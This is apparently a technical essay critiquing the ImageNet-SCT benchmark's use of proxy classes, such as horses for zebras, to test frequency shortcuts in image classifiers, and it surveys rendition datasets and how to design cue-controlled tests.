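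| Training class | Test proxy | Chosen for similar | Cue kept or removed, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Military aircraft | Texture | – |
| Wagon | Car | Texture | – |
| Humming bird | Lorikeet | Shape | – |
| Siamese cat | Tabby cat | Shape | Shape cue kept |
| Ox | Holstein | Shape | Shortcut kept, type not given (2025 paper) |
| Golden retriever | Labrador retriever | Shape | Weak shortcut kept (2025 paper) |
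| Tailed frog | Tree frog | Shape | Weak shortcut kept (2025 paper) |
| Zebra | Horse | Shape | Texture cue (stripes) removed |
| Container ship | Fishing vessel | Texture | Texture cue kept |
| Trailer truck | Fire truck | Shape | No shortcut identified |

The 2023 argument rests mainly on three pairs. Horses have nearly the same shape as zebras but no stripes, so a network that relies on stripes should do badly on them. Tabby cats have the same shape as Siamese cats, so a network that relies on that shape should do well. Fishing vessels are much smaller than container ships and have a somewhat different outline, but Wang and colleagues consider their texture similar, so a network that relies on texture should also do well on them. On this reading, good scores for the cats and the boats would not show that the network had learned anything beyond the cue. By contrast, the researchers found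 no shortcut for trailer truck, and they treat a good score on fire trucks as real generalisation.

Whether a proxy really keeps the cue needs checking. Wang and colleagues also reduced the renditions to the dominant frequencies for each class. With only the container-ship frequencies left, the plain ResNet18 labelled 21% of the fishing vessels "container ship", but it gave the same label to 34% of all the other pictures. If the vessels had kept that network's cue, they should have come out ahead. (With ResNet50 they did, by 49% to 32%.)

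The entry for Holstein has a different problem, which is that the proxy may not have kept the cue. HFSS had found a strong shortcut for ox in a ResNet50. The network's score on Holsteins was close to its ImageNet-SCT average, and in the 2025 paper Wang and colleagues attribute this score to the shortcut. But by the 2023 rule, Holsteins resemble oxen in shape and not in texture, so the cue would survive only if it were a shape, and they don't say whether it is. Inferring the cue's presence from the score is also circular, because if a decent score means that the proxy kept the cue and a poor one means that it didn't, no result can count against the explanation. A designer should mark every class "kept" or "removed" before testing a network on any of the pictures.

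### What counts as a correct answer

The networks' ten labels don't include "horse", so the only label counted as correct for a horse picture is "zebra". The TPR for horse is the share of the 70 horse pictures that the network labels "zebra", and the FPR is the share of the other 630 pictures that it labels "zebra". Labeling a horse "ox" lowers the TPR for horse and raises the FPR for Holstein, the proxy for ox.

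Some of the answers counted as correct are closer to the truth than others. A station wagon is a car, so "wagon" may be right for some of the car pictures. Holsteins are a breed of cattle, so an ox can be a Holstein. Tabby and Siamese cats are both domestic cats. But horses and zebras are different species. A lorikeet is a small parrot, and it is hard to see why a network that had learned what a hummingbird is would call a lorikeet a hummingbird.

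The scoring makes some sense because the network is a *closed-set* classifier. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) points out that such a classifier inevitably assigns a picture of an unknown class to one of the known ones. Of the ten labels, "zebra" is arguably the best for a horse, and a network that had learned a zebra's shape might well predict it.

But then the score depends on the other nine labels. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network gives a picture of a horse a 45% probability of being "ox", 35% "zebra" and 20% everything else. This counts as a failure. If the training set had not included oxen, and the other labels kept their relative probabilities, "zebra" would get 35/55, or 64%, and the same picture would count as a success, even though the network would be no better at recognizing zebras.

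The problem is different for a network trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, which include one for sorrel horses. If that network called a horse a zebra, it would be making a mistake, but ImageNet-SCT's scoring would give it credit.

### What a low score on horses can mean

Four kinds of picture help to separate the changes between the training photographs and the test:

1. a photograph of a zebra
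2. a drawing of a zebra
3. a drawing of a zebra without stripes
4. a drawing of a horse

The first drawing differs from the photograph in style. Leaving out the stripes removes the cue. Drawing a horse instead changes the species, and with it the ears, mane, proportions and usual coat colours. Comparing zebra photographs with drawn horses makes all three changes at once, so any of them could cause a fall in the score, although only the missing stripes relate to the shortcut. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* would call the change of style a *covariate shift* and the change of class a *semantic shift*. ImageNet-SCT combines these two shifts.

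An experiment in the 2025 paper gives some idea of how much the change of species could matter on its own. Wang and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs from ImageNet-10, whose ten classes roughly match CIFAR-10's. Eight of the ten class pairs keep the same kind of thing, such as ship to container ship or dog to golden retriever. The other two change the animal, from deer to ox and from horse to zebra.

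| Network | Horse to zebra | Deer to ox | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| ResNet34 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The two pairs that change the animal had the lowest scores with every network. HFSS had found no strong shortcut for horse in any of the three networks, so the low scores for zebras are hard to attribute to losing one. The comparison is imperfect because zebras have stripes, which no horse in the training set had, and the networks may have used a cue for horses that HFSS missed. Still, scores this low can evidently occur without the loss of a strong shortcut that HFSS could find.

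In a similar case from ImageNet-SCT, the ResNet18 trained with SIN showed no zebra shortcut at 5%, yet it labelled none of the 70 horses "zebra". Wang and colleagues take the augmented networks' low horse scores as a sign that frequency shortcuts remained. For this network, a simpler explanation is that horses don't look enough like zebras.

An obvious fix is to choose test classes that the training labels correctly describe. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) combined ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "ape" or "bear", trained networks on some members of each group and tested them on the rest. If a network has seen only poodles and terriers labelled "dog", for example, "dog" is still the correct label for a Dalmatian. Most of the networks still lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the unseen members.

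Relabelling the zebras in ImageNet-10 as "horse family" would make that label correct for horses too, but the network would still train on the same zebra photographs and learn the same rule. BREEDS works because each broad class has several members in training, which gives the network some evidence of what they have in common. Adding donkeys to the zebra class would supply that evidence, but it would also make stripes a less reliable cue during training. The designer would then be testing a different network, probably one that relies less on the shortcut.

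### Comparing cats with horses

Even if every proxy were equally close to its training class, ImageNet-SCT would still measure kept and removed cues on different classes. The difference between a kept class and a removed class has at least three parts:

score for tabby cats − score for horses = effect of the cue + difference in difficulty + difference in closeness to the training class

In an invented example, tabby cats score 45% and horses 15%. If horses with stripes would have scored 25%, stripes account for only 10 points of the 30-point gap. The remaining 20 come from other things that make drawn cats easier to classify than drawn horses, such as a more recognisable face or a closer match with the Siamese cats in training. ImageNet-SCT has no striped horses, so its results can't be used to work out how much of the gap is due to stripes.

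The imbalance between the pairs makes this worse. Horse is the only class that clearly removes a cue, although by the stated rule six other classes also match in shape and differ in texture. Seventy pictures may be enough to measure the response to horses fairly well, but they provide only one case for estimating the general effect of removing a cue. The effect of the missing stripes can't be separated from the effects of anything else peculiar to horses, such as their resemblance to oxen.

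### Cues from a handful of networks

Testing with these pairs also assumes that every network relies on the same cues. None of Wang and colleagues' six networks had all three shortcuts that the argument depends on, according to their 2023 interpretation of the 5% masks. For example, the tabby cat class keeps a cue that the plain ResNet18 may not depend on, and the horse class removes one that the SIN-trained network may never have used.

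Two networks of the same design may also rely on different cues. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) measured whether networks group objects by shape or by colour. Networks that differed only in their random starting values classified ordinary images about equally well, but varied greatly in how much they relied on shape. This reliance also rose and fell during the training of a single network. Building a test on cues found in one training run is therefore risky, although these experiments compared shape with colour, not texture.

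### A design with two proxies per class

The rest of this section describes a proposal, using zebra as the example. The proposal combines parts of published methods, but there are no results for the combined method, and the scores in the worked example are invented.

Developmental psychologists have long used a similar design. They show a child an object with a made-up name and ask which of two other objects has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same colour or texture. Ritter and colleagues adapted this design for networks. In one of their picture sets, the main object is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver guitar capo. This design sets two cues against each other. To measure the effect of a single cue, a test should use two proxies that differ in that cue and as little else as possible.

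#### Choosing the striped and the plain animal

The plain proxy can still be a horse. The striped one is harder to choose.

| Candidate | Stripes | Body like a zebra's | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra-print sofa | Yes | No | Changes the shape as well as the stripes |
| Okapi | On the legs and rump | Partly | Longer neck, different head |
| Zorse (a cross between a zebra and a horse) | Yes, often faint | Yes | Rare in art, and partly a zebra |
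| Horse in a zebra-print rug | Yes | Yes | The rug hides some of the outline |

A horse in a zebra-print rug is the best choice if the horse it is compared with wears a rug of a single colour. Both are then horses with partly covered outlines, so whatever makes a horse unlike a zebra affects both scores and should largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

The animals should also be about the same size in both sets, against similar backgrounds, because size and background can both affect how much a network relies on shape. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested networks on pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin. When the texture also filled the background, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched pictures by shape in 2% of trials. On a plain white background, the same network matched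 by shape slightly more often than by texture. All the networks also relied somewhat more on shape when the objects were smaller, perhaps because less of the texture was visible.

#### Asking people which class the proxies resemble

Before testing any network, the designer needs evidence that horses are acceptable stand-ins. Santurkar and colleagues devised a suitable check for BREEDS, in which they showed annotators two unnamed groups of training photographs and asked which group a new picture belonged to. Without names, the annotators had to judge by appearance. They did only slightly worse on unseen subclasses of each group than on new pictures of the familiar ones.

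For the zebra pair, annotators should see all ten ImageNet-10 groups and have the option of "none". If the only choices were zebras and hummingbirds, almost anyone would put a horse with the zebras, but the alternative that matters is oxen. If most people put plain horses with the oxen, it isn't strange for a network to do the same, and the designer should look for another proxy.

A second group of annotators can see only each animal's silhouette and rate how similar it is to a zebra's, say on a scale of 1 to 7. The striped and plain sets should have nearly the same average rating. If they don't, the designer can drop pictures until they do.

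#### Training a reference network without stripes

People may find horses similar to zebras in ways that a network can't easily learn from photographs of zebras. To check this, the designer trains a second network of the same type on the same photographs with the stripes removed, then tests it on plain horses. Its score shows how well a network can do on horses using only the rest of a zebra's appearance.

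One way to do this is to filter out the frequencies that carry the stripes, much as Şirin and colleagues deleted low frequencies. The filter has to apply to all ten classes, because if only the zebras lost those frequencies, the reference network would learn their absence as a new shortcut for zebras. The reference network also has to recognise most held-back zebras after the same filtering, because a network that has learned nothing about zebras is useless for comparison. Training with SIN is easier, but the SIN-trained network's shortcut for Siamese cats suggests that it is also riskier.

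#### Allowing "none of these"

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a *logit*, just before it converts the scores into probabilities. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that rejecting pictures whose highest logit is low can match or beat more specialised methods for detecting unknown classes, if the classifier is well trained.

Drawings will probably produce lower logits than photographs, whatever they show, so a cut-off based on photographs might reject most drawings because of their style. It is better to set the cut-off using renditions of the ten training classes, including ordinary striped zebras, so that the network accepts, say, 95% of them.

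Tartaglini and colleagues avoided labels. In each trial, they took the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer for a main picture, and recorded which of two other pictures produced the closer list. Every trial gives a result because the network doesn't have to label any picture correctly. But this method measures how the network represents the pictures, not how it classifies them. An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong shape bias, so a high percentage of shape matches doesn't prove that a network learned anything. A designer who uses this method needs untrained networks as a baseline.

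#### Reading the zebra result

Suppose that two networks and the reference give these results, with "none of these" allowed:

| Network | Striped horses labelled "zebra" | Plain horses labelled "zebra" | Plain horses labelled "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 14% | 10% | 80% |
| Reference | 41% | 40% | 35% |

A test with only plain horses would give A and B the same score of 10%, but adding striped horses shows a cue gap of 60 points for A and 4 points for B. The reference network labeled plain horses as zebras 40% of the time, so A's low score is not only because horses are poor proxies. A also gave 70% of the plain horses some other label, such as "ox", instead of rejecting them. B correctly rejected most of the plain horses, and its gap is about three pictures out of 70, which could easily be chance.

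People who glance at a horse in a zebra-print rug will sometimes take it for a zebra, so a model's gap above zero is not necessarily a fault. The annotators' gap is a useful comparison. A model's gap of 60 points is much stronger evidence of a fault if the annotators' gap is 5 points than if it is 50.

With this design, the gaps for different classes still can't be ranked against each other, because they don't measure the same thing. The design compares stripes with no stripes on horses, and a ship pair would compare something else on boats. It also doesn't help with classes for which nobody has named a cue. For other classes, the designer may know the cue but find no pair of proxies that differ only in that cue. Editing pictures of the training class may then be the only option.

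Each new network needs its own search for cues, preferably run on several copies of the network trained from different random starting values. If the search doesn't find a cue in a network, the pair of test classes for that cue is still useful as a control. For example, if the search finds no reliance on stripes but the striped horses score far above the plain ones, the search probably missed something.

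Collecting the pictures is feasible. For Ritter and colleagues' study, one author collected 90 photographs of objects, in 30 sets of three, in roughly two days of searching the web. At that rate, one person would need about 31 working days to collect 70 pictures for each of two proxies in ten classes, or 1,400 in all. Unusual pictures, such as paintings of horses wearing zebra-print rugs, will take longer to find.

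## Collecting art, sketch and toy images that the model has not seen

A test designer looking for paintings of horses wearing zebra-print rugs can reuse much of the method behind the large rendition benchmarks, which was to search for art by style and remove wrongly labelled images. But those benchmarks were meant to show the right object in an unfamiliar style, and they include no record of whether a particular cue, such as stripes, is still present.

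### Five rendition test sets

| Test set | Classes | Images | Where the pictures came from | How the builders filtered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 9,991 | Existing collections and Google Images | Kept only classes that the sources shared |
| DomainNet | 345 | About 600,000 | Image search engines and a drawing game | Two annotators had to agree on each search result |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 50,000 | Google Images | Cleaned by hand |
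| ImageNet-R | 200 | 30,000 | Mainly Flickr, plus ImageNet-Sketch | Paid annotators, then graduate students |
| ImageNet-SCT | 10 | 700 | Not reported | Not reported |

Li, Yang and colleagues built PACS (*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, 2017) because earlier benchmarks compared photographs with other photographs, for example from a different camera. More photographs are usually easy to get, but sketches and particular styles of art are scarce, so a model has to rely on what it learned from other kinds of images. PACS uses the seven classes that two sketch collections, a photograph collection and Google Images had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person.

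To build DomainNet, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018, *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*) searched for a class name plus a style, such as "aeroplane painting". This produced 1.2 million pictures, many of them irrelevant. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours filtering them, and kept a picture only if both people who looked at it agreed. That left 423,500 pictures, or 35%. If the 2,500 hours are the annotators' combined time, each judgement took less than four seconds, which is enough to see whether a picture shows an aeroplane but not to note much else about it. The researchers also added 172,500 doodles by players of the online game "Quick, Draw!". The total is then 596,000, although a table in the paper gives 569,010, perhaps because somebody swapped two digits.

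ImageNet-Sketch covers every class in the full ImageNet, with 50 pictures each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and limited the results to black and white. (This is a different Wang from the one who created ImageNet-SCT.) They started with 100 pictures per class and deleted those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 were left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

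The original ImageNet annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, instead searched mainly on Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then selected the images that showed the right class, such as those of lighthouses among the results for "lighthouse cartoon". Finally, graduate students checked the remaining images and removed those with a wrong label or more than one correct label.

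ImageNet-SCT follows ImageNet-R's example but is much smaller. Wang and colleagues collected 70 pictures per class in seven styles (art, cartoon, deviantart, painting, sculpture, sketch and toy), an average of ten per style. They don't report where they found the pictures, who checked the labels or whether anyone looked for duplicates. Six of the ten test proxies (military aircraft, lorikeet, tabby cat, Labrador retriever, tree frog and fire truck) are also ImageNet-R classes, so anyone who tests a model on both sets should first check whether the sets share pictures.

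The larger sets also contain renditions of ImageNet-10 classes, which ImageNet-SCT lacks. ImageNet-R includes zebras, hummingbirds and golden retrievers, and ImageNet-Sketch covers all ten classes. A designer can therefore test an ImageNet-10 network on drawn zebras as well as drawn horses, to separate the effect of the style from the effects of the missing stripes and the change of species.

### Choosing the classes and the pictures

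Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as radiators, are harder to find than those of others, such as strawberries. With all thousand classes, annotators would also have had to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. The researchers wanted fewer wrong labels and wanted any mistake by a model to be a glaring one.

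Both reasons make sense for a general benchmark, but following them probably makes shortcuts harder to detect. A crude cue is often enough to separate very different classes, as stripes were in ImageNet-10, although ImageNet-R does happen to have a second striped class, the tiger. Objects that people like to draw may also tend to have bold, recognisable markings, though nobody seems to have intended this when building these sets.

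The search terms also affect how many of the pictures contain the cue. A search for "zebra cartoon" will mostly return typical zebras, and the search engine may itself rank pictures with a classifier that relies on stripes. Better search terms name materials or techniques that tend to remove the stripes, such as "bronze zebra" or "zebra silhouette". The word "deviantart" is a poor search term because artists post work of every kind on that website, so the term hardly restricts what a picture looks like.

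#### Label checks can remove the pictures that matter

The usual quality control for renditions could remove exactly the pictures that a cue-removed test needs. Suppose a search finds a plain wooden zebra with no stripes. An annotator with four seconds to decide may well say it isn't a zebra, and the picture is even more likely to be removed if two annotators have to agree that it is one. The remaining set would look cleaner but favour models that rely on the shortcut. This is an inference from how the checks work, and none of the benchmark papers measured the effect.

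Two groups of annotators should answer separate questions. One group sees each picture with its source, such as a museum caption that calls a carving a zebra, and decides whether the label is right. The other marks whether the picture has stripes, and may answer "unclear". If annotators can't recognise the animal without the caption, the designer should leave the picture out of the main score, because it isn't reasonable to expect a network to recognise it either.

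#### Keeping only the pictures that a model gets wrong

Another way to make a hard test is to keep only pictures that an existing network misclassifies. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues, who report results on it, point out that pictures solvable by simple spurious cues are especially rare in such a set, which seems to make it ideal for testing shortcuts.

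However, the filter removes the pictures on which a shortcut succeeded, so no cue-kept group remains and the cue gap can't be calculated. The filter is also tuned to the weaknesses of one network. ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on ImageNet-A mostly because of how the builders chose the pictures, so comparing that score with another network's is unfair to ResNet-50.

Keeping only the pictures that a network misclassifies also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures are mislabelled, and a network gets 60% of the other 980 right. The filter keeps the 392 it gets wrong, plus nearly all of the 20 mislabelled pictures, because a correct prediction doesn't match a wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to almost 5%. ImageNet-R's builders describe no filter of this kind, and a designer of cue tests should probably do without one too.

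### Copies and stray photographs

Before adding the ImageNet-Sketch drawings to ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, entirely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which the original search had collected incorrectly. They don't report how many images had each fault, so readers can't calculate an error rate from this list.

The mirrored copies were added to fill up small classes. They do little harm to the average score but make it look more certain than it is. Suppose a class has 25 real sketches and their 25 mirror images, and a network gives the same answer for both images in each pair. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error calculated from 50 images is about 14 percentage points either way. The real margin, based on 25 images, is about 20.

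Copies are easy to find in a small set. A set of 700 pictures has 244,650 possible pairs, so a computer can compare every pair, including mirrored versions, using the lists of numbers that a trained network computes for the pictures. A person can then look at the closest matches. Checking for copies is even more important in web collections. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used a version of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, that had only about 200 million pictures left after near-duplicates were removed.

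In the same study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues audited the styles of images in twelve well-known test sets. They labelled 1,000 images from each set as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Almost every set that was supposed to contain a single kind of image contained some of another. In ImageNet-R and in four parts of DomainNet (real, clipart, painting and infograph), at least 5% of the images were of the wrong kind. Photographs in a rendition test usually raise the score of a network trained on photographs, so the researchers consider earlier scores on these sets inflated.

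Some of the strays may be a matter of definition. Mayilvahanan and colleagues generally class a picture as "natural" if its fine texture survives, and as a rendition if the texture is flat or simplified. A photograph of a plush dog or a marble lion shows the fine texture of plush or marble, so it could count as natural under this rule, although ImageNet-R deliberately includes toys and sculptures. Two of ImageNet-SCT's seven styles are open to the same doubt. The doubt is partly justified, because a photographed toy has the lighting, focus and depth of the photographs the network has seen in training. A designer should decide in advance whether photographs of toys count, and report them separately in any case.

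### What each style leaves of a cue

The table shows how each style in ImageNet-SCT usually affects four kinds of cue. Most entries are inferred from how such pictures generally look, not from counting pictures in any dataset. The entry for colour in sketches is the best supported, because ImageNet-Sketch's search allowed only black and white, and Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the sketches in PACS have no colour.

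| Style | Colour | Texture and markings | Outline | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | Removed if black and white | Fine texture mostly gone, bold markings often drawn in | Kept and emphasised | Usually blank |
| Cartoon | Kept but flat, sometimes invented | Fine texture gone, markings simplified | Kept, with exaggerated proportions | Blank or simplified |
| Painting | Usually kept | Markings kept, fine texture replaced by brushwork | Usually kept | Often a full scene |
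| Sculpture | That of the material, unless painted | That of the material, markings often lost | Kept, but varies with the viewpoint | Plinth, gallery or garden |
| Toy | Often kept | Markings often kept, fur replaced by plush or plastic | Simplified and rounded | Shop, table or plain |
| Art, deviantart | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Whether an image style keeps or removes a cue depends on the class. A black-and-white sketch of a golden retriever removes the coat colour, but a sketch of a zebra loses very little, because zebras are already black and white. A plush toy can keep the animal's colours and markings while changing its proportions, so a network that relies on stripes may do better on toy zebras than on bronze ones. Sketches can also keep some texture. In ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet (an early and fairly small network) classified a drawing of an Afghan hound as a mop. Wang,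 Ge and colleagues suspect that the drawn fur, which looks much like the head of a mop, caused the error.

Their results on PACS suggest that the differences between styles matter. They trained AlexNet on three of the four styles and tested it on the fourth, with and without penalizing its early layers for predicting the class from small patches alone. The image counts come from *Fuse and Attend* (2022), a later study that used the same dataset.

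| Style held back for testing | Images | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.0% | 64.1% |

The penalty helped most on sketches, where the best of the method's four versions gained ten points and the other three gained about eight. Wang, Ge and colleagues explain this by colour, which is usually a local cue and which a network can still exploit in the other three styles but not in sketches. That is plausible, but sketches also lack most fine texture and background, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

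The average also depends on how the four accuracies are weighted. Without the penalty, their mean is 67.0%, which is the figure the paper reports. Counting every image equally gives 63.7%, because sketches make up 39% of PACS. Both figures are correct, and the three-point difference comes from the weighting, not the network.

Hendrycks and colleagues give some evidence that renditions as a whole weaken texture cues. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the 200 ImageNet-R classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Training it on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, which disrupts their textures, reduced its error on the renditions to 58.5%. This training probably wouldn't have helped if the renditions had kept all their texture cues. But the network still misclassified more than half of the renditions, and an average over 200 classes and many styles can't show which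 cues were missing from which pictures.

#### The same styles, two different mixtures

A test set with several styles mixes pictures that keep a given cue with pictures that lack it, and the proportions vary by class. The invented counts below are for ten pictures in each of ImageNet-SCT's styles, with stripes as the cue for zebras and coat colour as the cue for golden retrievers.

| Style | Zebras with stripes | Retrievers with a golden coat |
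|---|---|---|
| Art | 9 | 8 |
| Cartoon | 9 | 8 |
| Deviantart | 9 | 8 |
| Painting | 10 | 10 |
| Sculpture | 3 | 2 |
| Sketch | 8 | 0 |
| Toy | 9 | 9 |
| Total out of 70 | 57 | 45 |

Suppose a network relies on both cues equally, and scores 95% where the cue is present and 10% where it is absent. It will score 79% on the zebras and 65% on the retrievers. The entire difference comes from the sketches and a few other pictures in which the coat isn't golden, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned zebras better. Adding more sketches would widen the gap, and replacing the sketches with toys would nearly close it.

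Scores for each style are more informative than one average, but they don't solve the problem, because even the sculptures in this example are mixed. Annotators need to mark each picture separately for each suspected cue. Marking 700 pictures for one cue would take two annotators about six hours in total, allowing a generous 15 seconds per picture.

### A new picture in a familiar style

Everything so far has assumed that the network was trained on photographs and almost no drawings. That is nearly true of networks trained only on ImageNet, but usually not of models trained on pictures scraped from the web, which may score well on paintings just because their training data included other paintings.

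In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a large network, ResNeXt-101, which misclassified 57.5% of ImageNet-R. Pretraining the same kind of network on about a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags reduced the error to 24.2%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, and without access to the pictures the researchers couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a new kind of data for this network. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of the usual ImageNet and was built by much the same process, only reduced its error from 63.9% to 62.8%. This comparison suggests that the renditions in the Instagram set made the difference, but it doesn't prove it, because that set was also far larger.

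#### Removing near-copies of the test pictures

CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, raised the same question on a larger scale because it was far more accurate on sketches and paintings than ImageNet networks were. The simplest explanation would be that its training data included the test pictures or near-copies of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), which shares some authors with the 2024 study, tested this explanation by removing the near-copies and training CLIP again.

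The researchers used ImageNet to decide which web pictures were too similar to the test pictures. They removed a web picture if it resembled a test picture more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. After this pruning, the web data were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet itself is. Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on sketches tends to rise with accuracy on photographs. From this trend, the researchers estimated that such a network would score about 14% on sketches if it matched the new CLIP on photographs. The new CLIP scored about 30 points higher. They concluded that close matches with the test pictures were not the main reason for CLIP's success, which they attributed to the size and diversity of its training data.

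The rule removes only training images that look like a particular test image. It would keep a charcoal drawing of a dog in an unusual pose, and any drawing of something that isn't in the test. CLIP could still have learned from these how drawings depict things in general.

#### Removing the style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random pictures from the deduplicated LAION set as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used 13,000 to train classifiers and the rest to check them. They then ran the classifiers over whole training sets. A strict threshold accepts only the pictures classified with the highest confidence, which gives a lower bound on the number of renditions. The default threshold gives a more balanced estimate.

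| Training set | Pictures | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% (about 5,000) | 1.2% (15,000) |
| LAION without duplicates | 200 million | 7.9% (16 million) | 13.9% (28 million) |
| The same, without near-copies of pictures in six test sets | 187 million | 6.4% (12 million) | 11.8% (22 million) |

By either count, pruning the near-copies left more than three quarters of the renditions in place. LAION also has at least a thousand times as many renditions as ImageNet, so a model trained on LAION has seen far more of the kind of image that is supposed to be new in a rendition test.

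The researchers then used the strict classifiers to extract two clean sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million pictures and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They also removed stray photographs from the rendition tests. CLIP trained only on LAION-Natural did markedly worse on renditions than standard CLIP's scores would suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that renditions in the training data explain a large part of CLIP's performance on renditions, and that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalising to new styles. They also trained CLIP on mixtures of the two sets and found that training on one kind of picture carries over to the other to some extent.

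The split's flaws could bias the results in opposite directions. The strict classifier rejected more than half of the natural pictures in the labelled samples, so LAION-Natural is smaller and narrower than the full set of photographs in LAION. This could explain some of the fall in performance, so the fairest comparison is with a mixed set of equal size. But about 5% of the pictures the classifier accepted in the final check weren't natural. At that rate, LAION-Natural would include almost three million renditions or ambiguous pictures, far more than ImageNet has, and CLIP might have done even worse without them.

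The two studies are compatible. CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of a particular sketch in its training data, but it benefits a great deal from training on other sketches. The second finding matters more here, because drawing every test picture by hand rules out copies but doesn't make the style unfamiliar to the model.

#### What a designer can do about it

Training a network from scratch on a known set of photographs, as Wang and colleagues did with ImageNet-10, largely avoids the problem. If ImageNet-10's classes are of average size and have ImageNet's usual share of renditions, perhaps 50 to 150 of its roughly 13,000 training pictures are renditions, and one person could find and remove them in an afternoon.

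If somebody else trained the model and the training data are public, the test designer can look up the training pictures nearest to each test picture, and can estimate how common each style is by labelling a random sample of a few thousand training pictures. If the data aren't public, the designer can't establish that a style is new to the model, and the report on the test should describe the pictures as renditions without calling them out-of-distribution.

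Another response is to use kinds of pictures that the web doesn't contain. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark meant to be out-of-distribution even for models trained on web-scale data. It uses artificial distortions instead of artistic styles, and the project included a laboratory study with human participants, which helps check whether the pictures are still recognisable. Like paintings, though, distorted pictures may still contain the stripes. The distortions also may not stay novel, because the dataset is public and could end up in future collections of web data, and anyone can generate similar distortions for training.

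A cue test doesn't require a style that the model has never seen. As long as the pictures with and without the cue are in the same style, training on drawings should help the model on both groups, although that training may also have taught it to manage without the cue. If a model trained on millions of drawings still recognises only the ones with stripes, unfamiliarity with drawings can't explain its failure on the others.

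## What the ImageNet-SCT results show

Wang and colleagues trained six networks on ImageNet-10 and tested them on the 700 renditions. The networks' average TPR fell from between 0.86 and 0.92 on the ImageNet-10 test photographs to between 0.37 and 0.49 on the renditions. Guessing among ten labels would give 0.10.

A drop in average accuracy is poor evidence about shortcuts, because the renditions differ from the training photographs in both style and class. The argument depends on which classes had high accuracy and which had low accuracy.

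| Test class | ResNet18 | ResNet18 + AutoAugment | ResNet18 + AugMix | ResNet18 + SIN | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Car | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Lorikeet | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Tabby cat | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 (corrected) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Holstein | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
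| Labrador retriever | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Tree frog | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Horse | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Fishing vessel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fire truck | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Average on photographs | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

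The networks have no label for horses, so "zebra" counts as the correct answer. The six networks together gave that answer only 10 times in 420 attempts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the missing stripes. They attribute the above-average scores for tabby cats and fishing vessels to shortcuts that remain in the images, "giving a false sense of generalization", but they regard the high scores on fire trucks as real generalisation.

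The horse scores fit this account. The rest of the table fits it much less well.

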